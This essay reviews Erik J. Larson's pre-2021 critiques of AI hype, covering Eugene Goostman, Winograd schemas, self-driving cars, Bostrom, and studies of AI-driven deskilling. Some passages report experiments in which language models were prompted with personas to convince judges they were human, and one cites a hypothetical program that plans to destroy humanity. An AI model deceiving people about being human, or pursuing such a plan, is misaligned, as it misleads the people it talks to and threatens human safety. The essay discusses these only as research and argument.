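# Erik J. Larson's early essays on AI hype, 2014 to 2020, and how they led to The Myth of Artificial Intelligence

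## What did Larson write about AI before his book, and where?

Erik J. Larson (born 1971) is an American computer scientist, entrepreneur and writer. His best-known work is *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, which Harvard University Press published in April 2021. The book argues that people constantly reason by guessing at explanations, that computers lack this ability, and that nobody knows how to program it. Larson had been making parts of that case since 2014 in a few short pieces criticizing what he saw as AI hype. One ran in *The Atlantic*, but most were probably blog posts for readers of the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank better known for opposing Darwin's theory of evolution.

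### Career

Larson came to the subject as a working engineer. In *Growing Up with Artificial Intelligence*, he dates his start in the field to 2000, at a company that tried to build a search engine by "knowledge representation and reasoning", in which people write facts and rules in a logical notation and a program derives answers from them. The attempt failed. Google meanwhile ranked pages by statistical evidence, such as the links people had made between them. By the time Larson left his employer in 2001, he thought it obvious that data and learning algorithms were the right way to do search, so he moved to machine learning, which builds programs that pick up patterns from examples. He also spent part of the early 2000s at Cycorp, whose Cyc project tries to give computers common sense by having people enter it by hand, and he applied Cyc to network security.

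Larson did research at the IC2 Institute of the University of Texas at Austin, which Mind Matters, a Discovery Institute site, calls a tech incubator. He received his doctorate in philosophy from the same university in 2009. According to the author note under Larson (2023), his dissertation combined analytic philosophy, computer science and linguistics. Its subject was a method for sorting pieces of text into semantic types. Also in 2009, he founded Knexient, a company that used his document classifier to process text, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A second company, Influence Networks, ranks colleges and universities and grew out of an algorithm that uses Wikipedia to estimate a person's influence. Mind Matters' *Hyping AI Hinders Innovation* (2021) introduces Larson as the founder of two DARPA-funded AI startups.

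He was making a living from the sort of AI he would soon criticise. By his own account, he set aside his doubts about futurists while the web was growing, and they returned around 2010, when AI seemed to him to be helping people manage large amounts of data without getting smarter in any way that mattered. He wrote that account to introduce the finished book, so it may make the events seem neater than they were.

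### The essays and their outlets

These are the known pieces on AI, or on science done with AI, from before the book:

- **July 2014:** "Eugene Goostman Is a Fraud", on a chatbot whose promoters said it had passed the Turing test.
- **12 November 2014:** *Yes, "We've Been Wrong About Robots Before," and We Still Are*, on forecasts of human-level AI.
- **14 May 2015:** *Questioning the Hype About Artificial Intelligence*, in *The Atlantic*, on the harm that hype does.
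- **Probably 2015:** "'Swarm' Science: Why the Myth of Artificial Intelligence Threatens Scientific Discovery", on brain research driven by big datasets.
- **13 July 2015:** "Big Neuroscience", in the journal *Inference: International Review of Science*, by its title on the same subject.

The blog posts survive as copies on other people's sites. The copy of the November post keeps Larson's byline and the time of publication, 5:55 in the morning. A religious blog reposted "'Swarm' Science" on 20 May 2017 as *On our latter day frankensteins and the end of science* (2017), without a byline or the original date. The text dates a petition by neuroscientists to the European Union to the previous year, and that petition was made in July 2014. It also treats *The Future of the Brain*, an essay collection published in late 2014, as recent. Both details point to 2015, as does the publication of "Big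 Neuroscience" that July.

Neither copy includes the name of the outlet that first published it. It was probably Evolution News & Views, as the Discovery Institute's news and opinion site was then called. The same religious blog also reproduced *Intelligent Design and Artificial Intelligence* (2017) by David Klinghoffer, who writes regularly for the Discovery Institute site. This evidence is circumstantial, and a dated original would settle the question.

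Mind Matters opened in 2018, so it cannot have been the first to publish anything Larson wrote in 2014 or 2015, though it is often credited as an early outlet for him. It could have published his work between 2018 and the book's release, but the first two pages of his byline listing there show nothing from that period, and the site's two listings of articles tagged with his name mostly cover the book and what came after it. Older pages of the byline listing may include some.

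If they don't, all five essays fall within about a year, a much shorter span than "2014 to 2020" suggests. Larson later self-published *Benderland* (2016), a novel about an AI entrepreneur in Silicon Valley, which he has since described as the conceptual prequel to *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. In 2019 he wrote for *The Atlantic* again, about accidents such as the Notre-Dame fire.

### The Discovery Institute

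The Discovery Institute is the main organisation promoting intelligent design, the view that some features of living things point to an intelligent cause and that natural selection cannot account for them. *An Israeli Jew rejects "Why Evolution is True"*, a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, gives a hostile but useful summary of its campaign. After attempts to get the Bible's account of creation into public-school science classes failed in the courts, the campaign turned to teaching intelligent design, which a federal judge, John Jones, stopped in the Kitzmiller case of 2005. Since then, according to the post, the Institute has mostly just criticised evolution. It runs Evolution News and, through its Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, Mind Matters.

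Klinghoffer thought the link between intelligent design and AI was obvious, because both are about intelligence. His article reports a claim by Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, that no model successfully describes undirected Darwinian evolution, then turns directly to the human mind. The institute treats intelligence as a distinct cause that blind processes can't imitate, so it has a stake in the claim that machines can't have intelligence either.

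The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit criticised the Center in *I Did Warn You*, a blog post of September 2018. He complained that people with "a religious axe to grind" had started it and that its staff knew little about the field they were criticising. His example was a column by Michael Egnor, a surgeon, who had explained machine learning by comparing a computer to a book whose binding cracks where readers open it most. Shallit replied that a computer not only stores and retrieves information but also processes it, which requires operations such as comparing two values and branching on the result, and that a cracked binding performs no such operations. He added that Egnor had denied that machines can learn but had not defined "learn", and that Egnor's claim that only humans learn would surprise the many researchers who study learning in animals.

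Shallit's criticism seems right about that column but is too broad as a description of the Center, whose director, Marks, had worked on neural networks for decades. It also fits Larson badly, since he had trained and worked in the field. Shallit was not writing about him, and the 2014 posts are older than the Center.

The complaint about motive carries over better. Larson apparently wrote for the Institute's readers, and by 2023 he was a fellow of its Technology & Democracy Project. The November 2014 post even reflects that audience in one place, where Larson likens worry about superintelligence to "the global-warming scare". But neither that post nor "'Swarm' Science" mentions intelligent design or depends on it. Larson claimed that no program in 2014 could work out what a certain pronoun referred to, and whether that was true doesn't depend on who published it. A publisher's motives are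 a reason to check an argument about inference carefully, but they can't show that it fails.

### The mood of 2014 and 2015

Larson was questioning the hype about AI at a time when enthusiasm and fear were both growing. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that learned to classify photographs from labelled examples, had beaten every rival in the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies were rushing to adopt the technique, known as deep learning. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which warned that humans could become extinct if machines overtook them in general intelligence. Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning. Elon Musk speculated that people might end up as pets of the machines, and gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which works on such risks. The subject was also reaching a wider audience. *Questioning the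 Hype About Artificial Intelligence* notes that *The New York Times* ran "Artificial Intelligence as a Threat" in its Fashion and Style section. Years later, a review of Larson's book in the Australian magazine Inside Story recalled a Bank of England prediction that robots could take nearly half of all British jobs. In November 2015 *The New Yorker* published a long profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), with a subtitle that asked whether AI would bring "utopia or destruction".

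Other people had doubts about AI too, some of them much better known than Larson. The blog essay *Is AI a Myth* (2014) lists two from October 2014: the philosopher John Searle, who attacked Bostrom's assumptions in *The New York Review of Books*, and Michael Jordan, a leading machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, who thought the hype excessive. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, published his objections on Edge as *The Myth Of AI*, a title close to the one Larson later chose. They could all point to earlier forecasts that had been wrong. The science writer John Horgan, quoted in Mind Matters' *Why Did a Prominent Science Writer Come To Doubt the AI Takeover?* (2021), remembered editing an article decades before in which a computer scientist predicted that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance.

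### Narrow AI, general intelligence and three kinds of inference

One of the two distinctions Larson's essays rely on is between narrow AI and general intelligence. Narrow AI is a system built or trained for one kind of task, such as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. General intelligence is the ability to handle many different tasks, including new ones, as people do. A machine that had it would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Larson held in 2014 that the two differ in kind, and that accumulating narrow successes therefore brings general intelligence no closer. That claim doesn't follow from the definitions, which leave open whether a system trained on one task might turn out to be good at many.

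The other distinction is between kinds of inference. Larson uses "inference" to mean a conclusion someone draws from what they know and what they see. Logicians commonly sort inferences into three kinds, and a wet street can illustrate all three.

*Deduction* goes from premises to a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. For example, if rain always wets the street and it is raining, then the street is wet.

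*Induction* is inferring a general pattern from observed cases. If the street has been wet on every rainy morning this year, we might conclude that rain wets the street. That conclusion may be well supported, but one dry street on a rainy morning would contradict it. Larson classifies machine learning as induction because it extracts patterns from examples.

*Abduction* is reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. You open the curtains and the street is wet, although the forecast was dry. Rain in the night would explain that, so you suspect it rained.

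The modern notion of abduction comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who gave it a form in three lines:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

This would be a mistake as a deduction, because burst water mains and street-cleaning trucks also wet streets, so you can't infer rain from a wet street with any certainty. Peirce's third line allows for this. The logician John Woods, in *Abduction and Inference to the Best Explanation*, stresses that the conclusion is only that A deserves suspicion, which for Peirce was no ground for believing A. The next step is to test A. If the roofs and gardens are dry, the truck becomes a better guess than the rain. Woods says that a valid deduction preserves truth, a strong induction raises likelihood, and a successful abduction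 preserves ignorance while giving you a reason to act.

Two cases that Woods takes from astronomy show that a perfectly good abduction can be right or wrong. In the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Observers in Berlin then found Neptune. In 1859 Le Verrier reasoned the same way about Mercury, whose orbit departed from Newton's laws by 43 arcseconds a century, and wrongly proposed a planet called Vulcan. Nobody ever confirmed it, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the discrepancy without an extra planet.

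Peirce's schema also doesn't explain where A comes from, since the reasoner already has it by the second line. Woods calls finding A the selection stage and thinks it is by far the harder of the two stages to understand. Peirce attributed it to an instinct for guessing. Someone looking at a wet street thinks of rain or a cleaning truck within a second or so, without considering the thousands of irrelevant facts they know. To do that they draw on commonsense knowledge, the ordinary knowledge of how the world works that people use without noticing. Larson's first complaint about the machines of 2014 was that they lacked this knowledge.

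## What did the 2014 posts say that chatbots, Watson and self-driving cars lacked?

Larson's two posts of 2014 make much the same complaint about different machines. Each machine did something that takes intelligence in a person, and Larson thought each did it without knowing anything about the world. The July post is about a chatbot. The November post is about Deep Blue, Google's self-driving cars and Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*

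### Eugene Goostman

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. In the usual version, now called the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and then says which is the person. The machine passes if judges do no better than guessing.

The University of Reading ran such a test at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014. Bennie Mols, a science writer and one of the 30 judges, described the day in Communications of the ACM. Each judge had five five-minute sessions, and in each one chatted with a person on one side of the screen and a chatbot on the other. One of the five chatbots, Eugene Goostman, played a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine. It fooled ten judges, or 33%, and the Reading professor Kevin Warwick announced that it had passed the test.

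Larson called the program a fraud. He objected that it relied on canned, evasive replies, and that its persona made the test easier, since nobody expects a foreign 13-year-old to write perfect English or know very much. He also thought five minutes was too short, and pointed out that the program had fooled only a third of the judges.

Other critics had noticed the same things. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the program whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. The program couldn't choose and changed the subject to where Aaronson was from. It also said a camel has "something between 2 and 4" legs. Aaronson explained that the 30% pass mark came from Turing's prediction that machines would fool judges about 30% of the time by 2000, which Turing never made the condition for passing. The cognitive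 scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The New Yorker* that the result mostly showed how easily people can be fooled.

Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher whose examples Larson would borrow in November, objected to the whole approach. In *On Our Best Behaviour* (2014), he asked what we learn when "cheap tricks" produce a good semblance of intelligent behaviour, and answered that a science of AI should study the behaviour itself and what it depends on. Jaron Lanier made a related complaint that people lower their own standards to make machines look smart.

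Vladimir Veselov, who helped write the program, was just as modest about it, saying there had been "no scientific breakthrough, but lots of media noise". The word "fraud" therefore describes the publicity better than it describes the program.

### Would longer conversations have exposed it?

Larson suggested that longer chats would expose such tricks. Researchers can now test that suggestion on much better chatbots, built on language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Jones and Bergen (2026) describe the best-known experiment, first released in 2025, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. In each game, a judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes and then decided which was the human. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that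 recruits paid research participants, and they played 1,023 games.

Some models received only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matches keywords and resembles Goostman much more closely than any language model does. They later repeated the experiment on Prolific with 15-minute games that nobody could end early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead.

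The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | 5 minutes, all judges | 5 minutes, Prolific only | 15 minutes, Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 38% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 42% | – |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | 25% | – |
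| ELIZA | 23% | 27% | 17% |

Tripling the time did not let judges reliably identify the language models. ELIZA and LLaMa both did somewhat worse on Prolific in the longer games, as Larson would have expected, but the samples are small enough that chance could explain either drop. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) reexamined 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games and found no simple relationship between a conversation's length and how often judges were right. They also found that GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text, picked the human in 89% of the pairs, against about 55% for the human judges, so the machines' messages did differ from people's in ways that the judges mostly missed.

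Later tests in other settings gave mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that judges got 17 of 36 final verdicts right in a Finnish-language test, which the researchers had expected to be harder for a model. Speech is harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best English-speaking system to be human 38% of the time, compared with 87% for real people. The length of the dialogue made no significant difference there either.

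Larson's suggestion may well be right about programs like Goostman, but it fails for language models, at least in games of up to 15 minutes with ordinary judges. Jones and Bergen did not try games of an hour or more, or use expert judges.

Larson's objection to personas has held up better, because the models did not reliably pass without one. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus took this as a sign that the result was still largely about tricks. Jones and Bergen replied that tricks can't fully explain it, because a machine in their test has to seem more human than a real person the judge is talking to at the same time. They conceded that the human participants might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had also told them to act like teenagers who use slang.

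The two personas also serve different purposes. Goostman's excused wrong answers, whereas judges are more likely to recognize a language model because it knows too much. Some of the most accurate verdicts in the experiment came from judges who decided a witness was human because it didn't know something any AI would know. Few judges looked for the kind of ignorance that Goostman's persona excused. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, which is one reason Jones and Bergen regard the test as a measure of humanlikeness more than of intelligence.

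### The argument of the November post

The November post was a reply to a Bloomberg News article that forecast human-level AI within 25 years and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Larson argued roughly as follows:

1. Watson, Deep Blue and Google's cars each do one bounded task and are useless for anything else.
2. Human intelligence is general. It differs from theirs in kind and not in degree, so better machines of this sort bring it no closer.
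3. Understanding ordinary language takes commonsense knowledge, and also a sense of which piece of that knowledge is relevant.
4. Statistics about words supply neither, and no good theory suggests what would.
5. Machines will therefore seem stupid about commonsense things for a very long time. "Maybe forever."

The "global-warming scare" was a bad comparison for fears about AI. The evidence for warming is strong and comes from independent records of air temperature, ocean heat and melting ice. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change said that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet. If fears about AI resembled fears about the climate, that would be a reason to take them seriously. The five steps don't depend on the comparison, though.

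Davis and Marcus (2015) explained in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* that Watson worked mainly by matching words in a question to snippets of documents such as Wikipedia articles and then scoring the possible answers. It did some reasoning about categories, places and dates, for example to rule out an answer from the wrong period, but this contributed little to its success.

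The second step is weaker. Larson's evidence is that people obviously don't have a "play Jeopardy" program inside them. That is a good reason to think Watson is unlike a person, but it isn't evidence about machines that work differently from Watson. Larson did suggest that the obstacle might be a fundamental limit of computation, which would apply to every possible computer, but he qualified this with "perhaps" and gave no argument for it.

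Language models are the obvious problem for this step. Nobody built GPT-4.5 to play Turing's game. Jones and Bergen got it to play by describing the game in English, and the same model could also translate, summarise and write programs. In 2014 it was reasonable to assume that every new task would need its own machine, but that turned out to be wrong. Larson could still reply that a system can do many tasks without understanding any of them, though the claim about kinds would then depend on the third and fourth steps, about common sense.

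### Self-driving cars

Larson thought people were wrong to see Google's cars as a sign of humanlike intelligence. He wrote that the cars used GPS, cameras and a roof-mounted laser to locate themselves on a detailed map Google had already made, and that they improved by learning from earlier drives. The laser cost $80,000, he wrote, "so don't expect self-driving cars on the market anytime soon".

The price was a poor basis for a forecast. The sensor he meant, lidar, measures distances with laser pulses, and it became far cheaper as manufacturers began to mass-produce it. In late 2024 the Chinese company Hesai said it would sell its next model for under $200. That model is for ordinary cars with driver assistance and isn't equivalent to the old roof unit, but the drop in price is still large. A taxi company can also afford an expensive sensor more easily than a private buyer, because its cars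 earn fares all day.

Google's project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, six years after Larson's post. By September 2026 it served 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard's analysis of state data (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

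"Anytime soon" is vague enough that six years might not refute it, and hiring a driverless car is different from buying one. Larson's main point about the cars also still holds despite their success. Waymo still expands city by city, and a car that drives well through Denver is no evidence that a machine can handle unrelated tasks.

### The Styrofoam table and the alligator

Larson took two examples from Levesque to show what machines lacked. In the first, a large ball "crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam", and the question is what was made of Styrofoam. People answer "the table" without noticing that the sentence is ambiguous. If you change "Styrofoam" to "steel", they answer "the ball".

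Such a pair is called a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972. The two sentences differ by only a word or two, but the difference changes which noun the pronoun refers to. A program that follows a simple rule, such as always picking the nearest noun or always picking the subject, will therefore get one sentence right and the other wrong.

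That leaves the changed word as the only clue, and counting how often it appears near "ball" or "table" doesn't help much. Craft shops sell Styrofoam balls, and hardly anybody makes Styrofoam tables, so the counts would probably favour the ball, which is the wrong answer. To answer correctly, you have to know that Styrofoam is weak and that when one thing crashes through another, the weaker one usually gives way.

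The second example is the question of whether an alligator can run a steeplechase. People rarely write about alligators and steeplechases together, so there is almost nothing to count. Someone who has never considered the question can still answer it in a moment by thinking of an alligator's short legs and the height of the fences.

Real systems of the time failed in this way. In June 2015, Davis and Marcus tried Google Translate on "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working". It correctly chose the German for "labours" in the first and "functions" in the second, because each verb often appears near the German word for its subject. When they put a few words between subject and verb, as in "The telephone on the desk is working", the program swapped the verbs, using "labours" for the telephone and "functions" for the electrician.

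### What happened to the Winograd test

Levesque had proposed Winograd schemas as a replacement for the Turing test, partly because evasion and charm don't help in answering them. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts the test's history. Guessing gets about half the answers right, and people get about 95%. In the only competition, held in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a related set of pronoun problems. In May 2019 Kocijan, then a graduate student, and colleagues reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences by further training a language model on similar problems. By November another team had reached 90.1%.

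Larson was therefore right that no system in 2014 had a chance of answering such questions, but five years later the best systems scored close to human level. They did this by learning statistical patterns from text, the approach he had ruled out. However, his argument was only about counting which words appear together, and these systems did much more than that.

In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that the test would attract clever brute-force techniques that passed it without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the test's creators, think he was right. They cite three explanations from other researchers for the high scores: lenient scoring, giveaway clues in the sentences, and leakage of relevant material into the models' training data. When those researchers corrected for these problems, the scores fell significantly.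 Models that chose the right noun also often failed to pick the right explanation for that choice.

The giveaway clues can't account for much of the result. Reviewers found them in 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. Even if the system that scored 90.1% got all 37 right, it must have got almost 89% of the others right. The possibility that the system had seen the sentences in training is harder to dismiss, because Davis had put the schemas on the web. Larson's alligator example is now useless as a test because so many people have discussed it there.

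New questions are a better test. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, came out in 2024, and its makers keep most of the questions private. People averaged about 84%, and the best model at the time scored about 42%. By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached about 76%. Models had kept improving, though Marcus still listed common sense among their weaknesses in 2025. He wanted a harder test, in which a machine would watch a new television programme and answer questions about it, and estimated that doing this properly would cost $25 million to $50 million.

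Testing models on variations of the Styrofoam sentence could settle the matter. Suppose the ball crashed through the table because it was made of velk, an invented material that snaps like a dry cracker. Then "it" should refer to the table. If velk is instead harder than granite, "it" should refer to the ball. No model can have memorised facts about velk. A model that had learned something general about strong and weak materials should do well on hundreds of such variations and give the right reasons, while one that relied on old associations between words should do badly.

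If a model did pass, a sceptic could still say that its knowledge was only what Larson called "simulated". They would then be disagreeing about how the model produced its answers, which Levesque thought AI researchers should have been studying all along. More test scores would not settle that disagreement, but research on the model's internal workings might.

Neither of the 2014 posts mentions abduction. Larson comes closest in the November post, when he says that picking out the relevant knowledge is "even trickier" than having it. A reader of the Styrofoam sentence has to consider the table's strength and ignore its colour, its price and everything else they know about tables. This is much like seeing a wet street and thinking of rain. In 2014 Larson called this ability a mystery and did not try to say what kind of inference it involved.

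## Why did the 2015 Atlantic essay say that AI hype does harm?

In his May 2015 essay *Questioning the Hype About Artificial Intelligence*, Larson turned from what machines lacked to how talk about them affected people. He wrote little about how the machines worked. He complained that people who keep hearing that machines will soon outthink them come to expect less of themselves. Larson (2021) recalled in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* that most reactions to the essay were dismissive.

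### A premise shared by optimists and alarmists

The optimists in the essay are Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, MIT researchers whose book *The Second Machine Age* (2014) forecast that machines would take over dull and dangerous jobs and make people better off. The alarmists include Musk, Bostrom and Louis Del Monte, a former IBM researcher who thought AI was coming so fast that the changes could be cataclysmic. Larson argued that both camps assume truly intelligent machines are coming soon, and that the evidence for this was much more open to dispute than either camp admitted.

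The philosopher Daniel Dennett also doubted the singularity, the supposed moment when machines surpass human intelligence and take over. In *The Singularity*, Dennett (2015) compared it to an urban legend, a thrilling story with just enough scientific plausibility to keep it going.

Musk certainly held the premise. In a comment that appeared briefly on the website Edge in November 2014, he expected a risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also expected true machine intelligence, but most of their economic argument works without it. The New York Review of Books gave the example of American car factories, where a human spot welder cost about $25 an hour and a robot about $8. A factory owner can choose the robot to save money without believing that it understands anything.

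Bostrom fits the description worst, because he says in the preface to *Superintelligence* that his argument does not depend on a breakthrough being close or on anyone being able to predict when one will come. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of the book, quotes his summary of expert opinion. Bostrom thought human-level machine intelligence had "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by the middle of the century, and some chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later.

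His case for acting early rests on how hard the problem is. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine safe, and finding out could take decades, it makes sense to start decades ahead. Brundage complained that many opinion pieces tried to refute such worries by listing the limits of current AI, which doesn't address this argument. He did not name Larson, but the complaint fits the essay well.

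Bostrom's argument requires superintelligence to be possible, and probable enough to justify the work. Larson could have disputed this. Instead, in the introduction to his 2021 book, he called the future of AI a scientific unknown, which does not refute Bostrom's argument. He also accused Bostrom there of talking as if human-level AI were inevitable, but the passage Brundage quotes shows that this was unfair.

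### The New Humanists

For technical doubts about AI, Larson pointed readers to Michael Jordan's introduction to *Frontiers in Massive Data Analysis*, a 2013 report from the US National Research Council. Larson wrote that Jordan raised technical challenges, but Larson did not describe any of them. The report is about drawing sound conclusions from very large datasets, not whether a computer can be intelligent.

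Larson gave most of his space to a group of writers he called the New Humanists:

- **Nicholas Carr**, a former editor at the *Harvard Business Review*, asked in "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" whether life online was crowding out serious reading. He later wrote about the automation of everyday life.
- **Jaron Lanier** objected to treating people as helper bees for a digital hive. He thought Wikipedia was the perfect example, because it subordinates each contributor's intelligence and expertise to the communal project.
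- **Matthew Crawford**, a political philosopher who became a motorcycle mechanic, defended manual work in *Shop Class as Soulcraft*. Larson read the book as a warning about losing oneself in digital abstractions.
- **Andrew Keen**, a former Silicon Valley entrepreneur, argued in *The Cult of the Amateur* that blogs and other user-written sites were lowering the standards of writing and journalism.

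According to Larson, they all believed that real intelligence comes from human minds, and that fascination with computer intelligence diminishes the human kind. That is a lot to attribute to four writers with such different subjects. Keen was mostly attacking the amateur web. Crawford was mostly defending skilled trades, and someone could agree with all of *Shop Class as Soulcraft* and still expect human-level AI within ten years.

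Larson also got the history slightly wrong. He credited Carr with an opening salvo in 2007 and wrote that Keen's book followed shortly afterwards. Carr's article came out in 2008, a year after Keen's book, and Lanier had started before either of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Jaron Lanier* (2010) quotes him writing in 2006 that "the hive mind is for the most part stupid and boring". Larson's label for these critics was a natural one, and other journalists used it too. The Los Angeles Times notice called Lanier a "technology humanist" five years before Larson's essay, and NDTV's *Techno-Sceptics' Objection Growing Louder*, a feature on similar critics, suggests that "humanists" may be the best word for them.

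### If computers must lack real intelligence

Larson's main claim, in the essay's last paragraph, was that exaggerated talk about robots "can only do harm" if common sense is correct and computers "must lack real intelligence". He thought such talk put people's standards, and their own intelligence, at risk. "Common sense" here means the ordinary opinion that minds and machines are different, not the knowledge of tables and Styrofoam that he had written about in 2014.

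He did not argue for the "if" part. He came closest when he said that most people understand the difference between human minds, or souls, and the cold logic of machines. Many people do believe in such a difference, but that belief doesn't show that no computer could ever be intelligent, which is what "must" requires.

"Real intelligence" could also mean either consciousness, which Larson mentions in his closing lines, or the ability to solve many kinds of problems. If he meant consciousness, the alarmists could accept his point and still be afraid. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Larson quotes in the book, imagines a program that will form and carry out a plan to destroy humanity. Learning that the program is also conscious wouldn't change anyone's prediction of what it will do. Larson answered that stories about machines coming alive are what make people care about AI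 in the first place, which may be true but doesn't make the unconscious program any safer.

If he meant ability, he needed an argument that computers can never have it, and the essay doesn't contain one.

Even if we accept the "if" part, "only harm" is too strong. Hype draws money and talented people into a field, and some of them build useful things such as translation software. Warnings can also be useful even if what they warn about never happens. Brundage thought Bostrom's work would also help people design less powerful AI systems, even if nobody ever built a superintelligent one.

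But hype could do the harm Larson feared even if computers can be intelligent. Suppose a student gives up Japanese because she has read that machines will replace all translators within five years. If it takes thirty, hype has led her to give up a career she could have had, even though machines did eventually replace translators. Larson tied this fairly plausible worry to a much more doubtful claim about computers, but it doesn't depend on that claim.

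### Hype and reliance

The worry still needs evidence. Larson offered only Lanier's suggestion that, when progress in AI becomes the benchmark, people begin to place their tools above themselves in subtle ways. He did not describe a case in which this had happened or explain how anyone could detect it.

The effects of relying on machines are much easier to study. Carr had argued that pilots may lose their skills because they now hold the controls for only a few minutes on a typical flight. Since 2025, researchers have measured similar effects among people who use AI.

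The best-known study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four Polish clinics had introduced software that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the doctor's screen. The doctors used it for only some patients. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all very experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

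A drop of six percentage points in three months is alarming if loss of skill caused it, but the study was observational and other things changed. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with the software, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. Even with the software, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Their skills may have fallen further than the software could make up for, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

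Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment, which deals with that sort of problem. They asked 52 programmers to complete a task with a Python library they didn't know, and gave only half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. This is good evidence that using AI can stop people from learning something new, at least over a single session, but not that it makes them lose what they already know.

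If anything, these two studies support Carr's worry about automation more than Larson's worry about what people believe, since neither is about hype. A doctor can think of the software as a dumb pattern-matcher and still scan the screen less carefully when it is there to help. The results also don't require that computers lack intelligence, since people may be more tempted to depend on machines as the machines get better.

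*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), a survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, comes closer to Larson's claim. They asked 319 people who used generative AI at work what they had used it for and how much critical thinking they had done. Those who were more confident that the AI could do a task reported thinking less critically about it, while those who were more confident in themselves reported thinking more. Larson would predict this pattern, but the answers are self-reported, and trusting a program to summarise a report is very different from believing that machines will overtake humanity. Some of that trust may also have been deserved, in which case checking less was a sensible way to save time.

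Hype could still be one cause of unwise reliance. Dennett himself feared that people would give authority to machines too stupid to deserve it, and exaggerated claims would make that more likely. Larson's essay gives no evidence of this effect, but researchers could test for it by giving two groups of language students the same translation software and telling only one group that it will soon outdo every human translator. If that group practised less and translated worse than the other a year later, the result would support Larson's claim.

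### Lanier's myth and Larson's

Lanier had described the harm in more detail six months before Larson, in "The Myth of AI", a talk that Edge published in November 2014. He had worked on face recognition himself, and said that "the mythology is the problem, not the algorithms". By mythology he meant the idea that programs are a kind of creature and will inevitably surpass us, and he thought this idea did damage in several ways.

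One of Lanier's examples is the cycle of "AI winters", in which researchers promise too much, disappoint their backers and lose their funding. He admitted that this was a common complaint. His other examples are more original. He said that Netflix's recommendations distracted viewers from how few films it had available for streaming. People accepted the suggestions as intelligent because they had nothing to compare them with. The system also learned from choices that its own suggestions had influenced, so nobody could tell how much it was measuring people's tastes and how much it was manipulating them.

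Lanier's most serious example is translation. Translation programs learn from examples produced by millions of human translators, and they need new ones every day because language and events keep changing. Lanier argued that when companies present the program as a freestanding mind, everyone forgets the translators and nobody pays them. This harm is real and more specific than anything in Larson's essay, but the mythology probably doesn't cause much of it. A company that can collect examples for free has a good reason not to pay for them, whatever its customers believe about AI.

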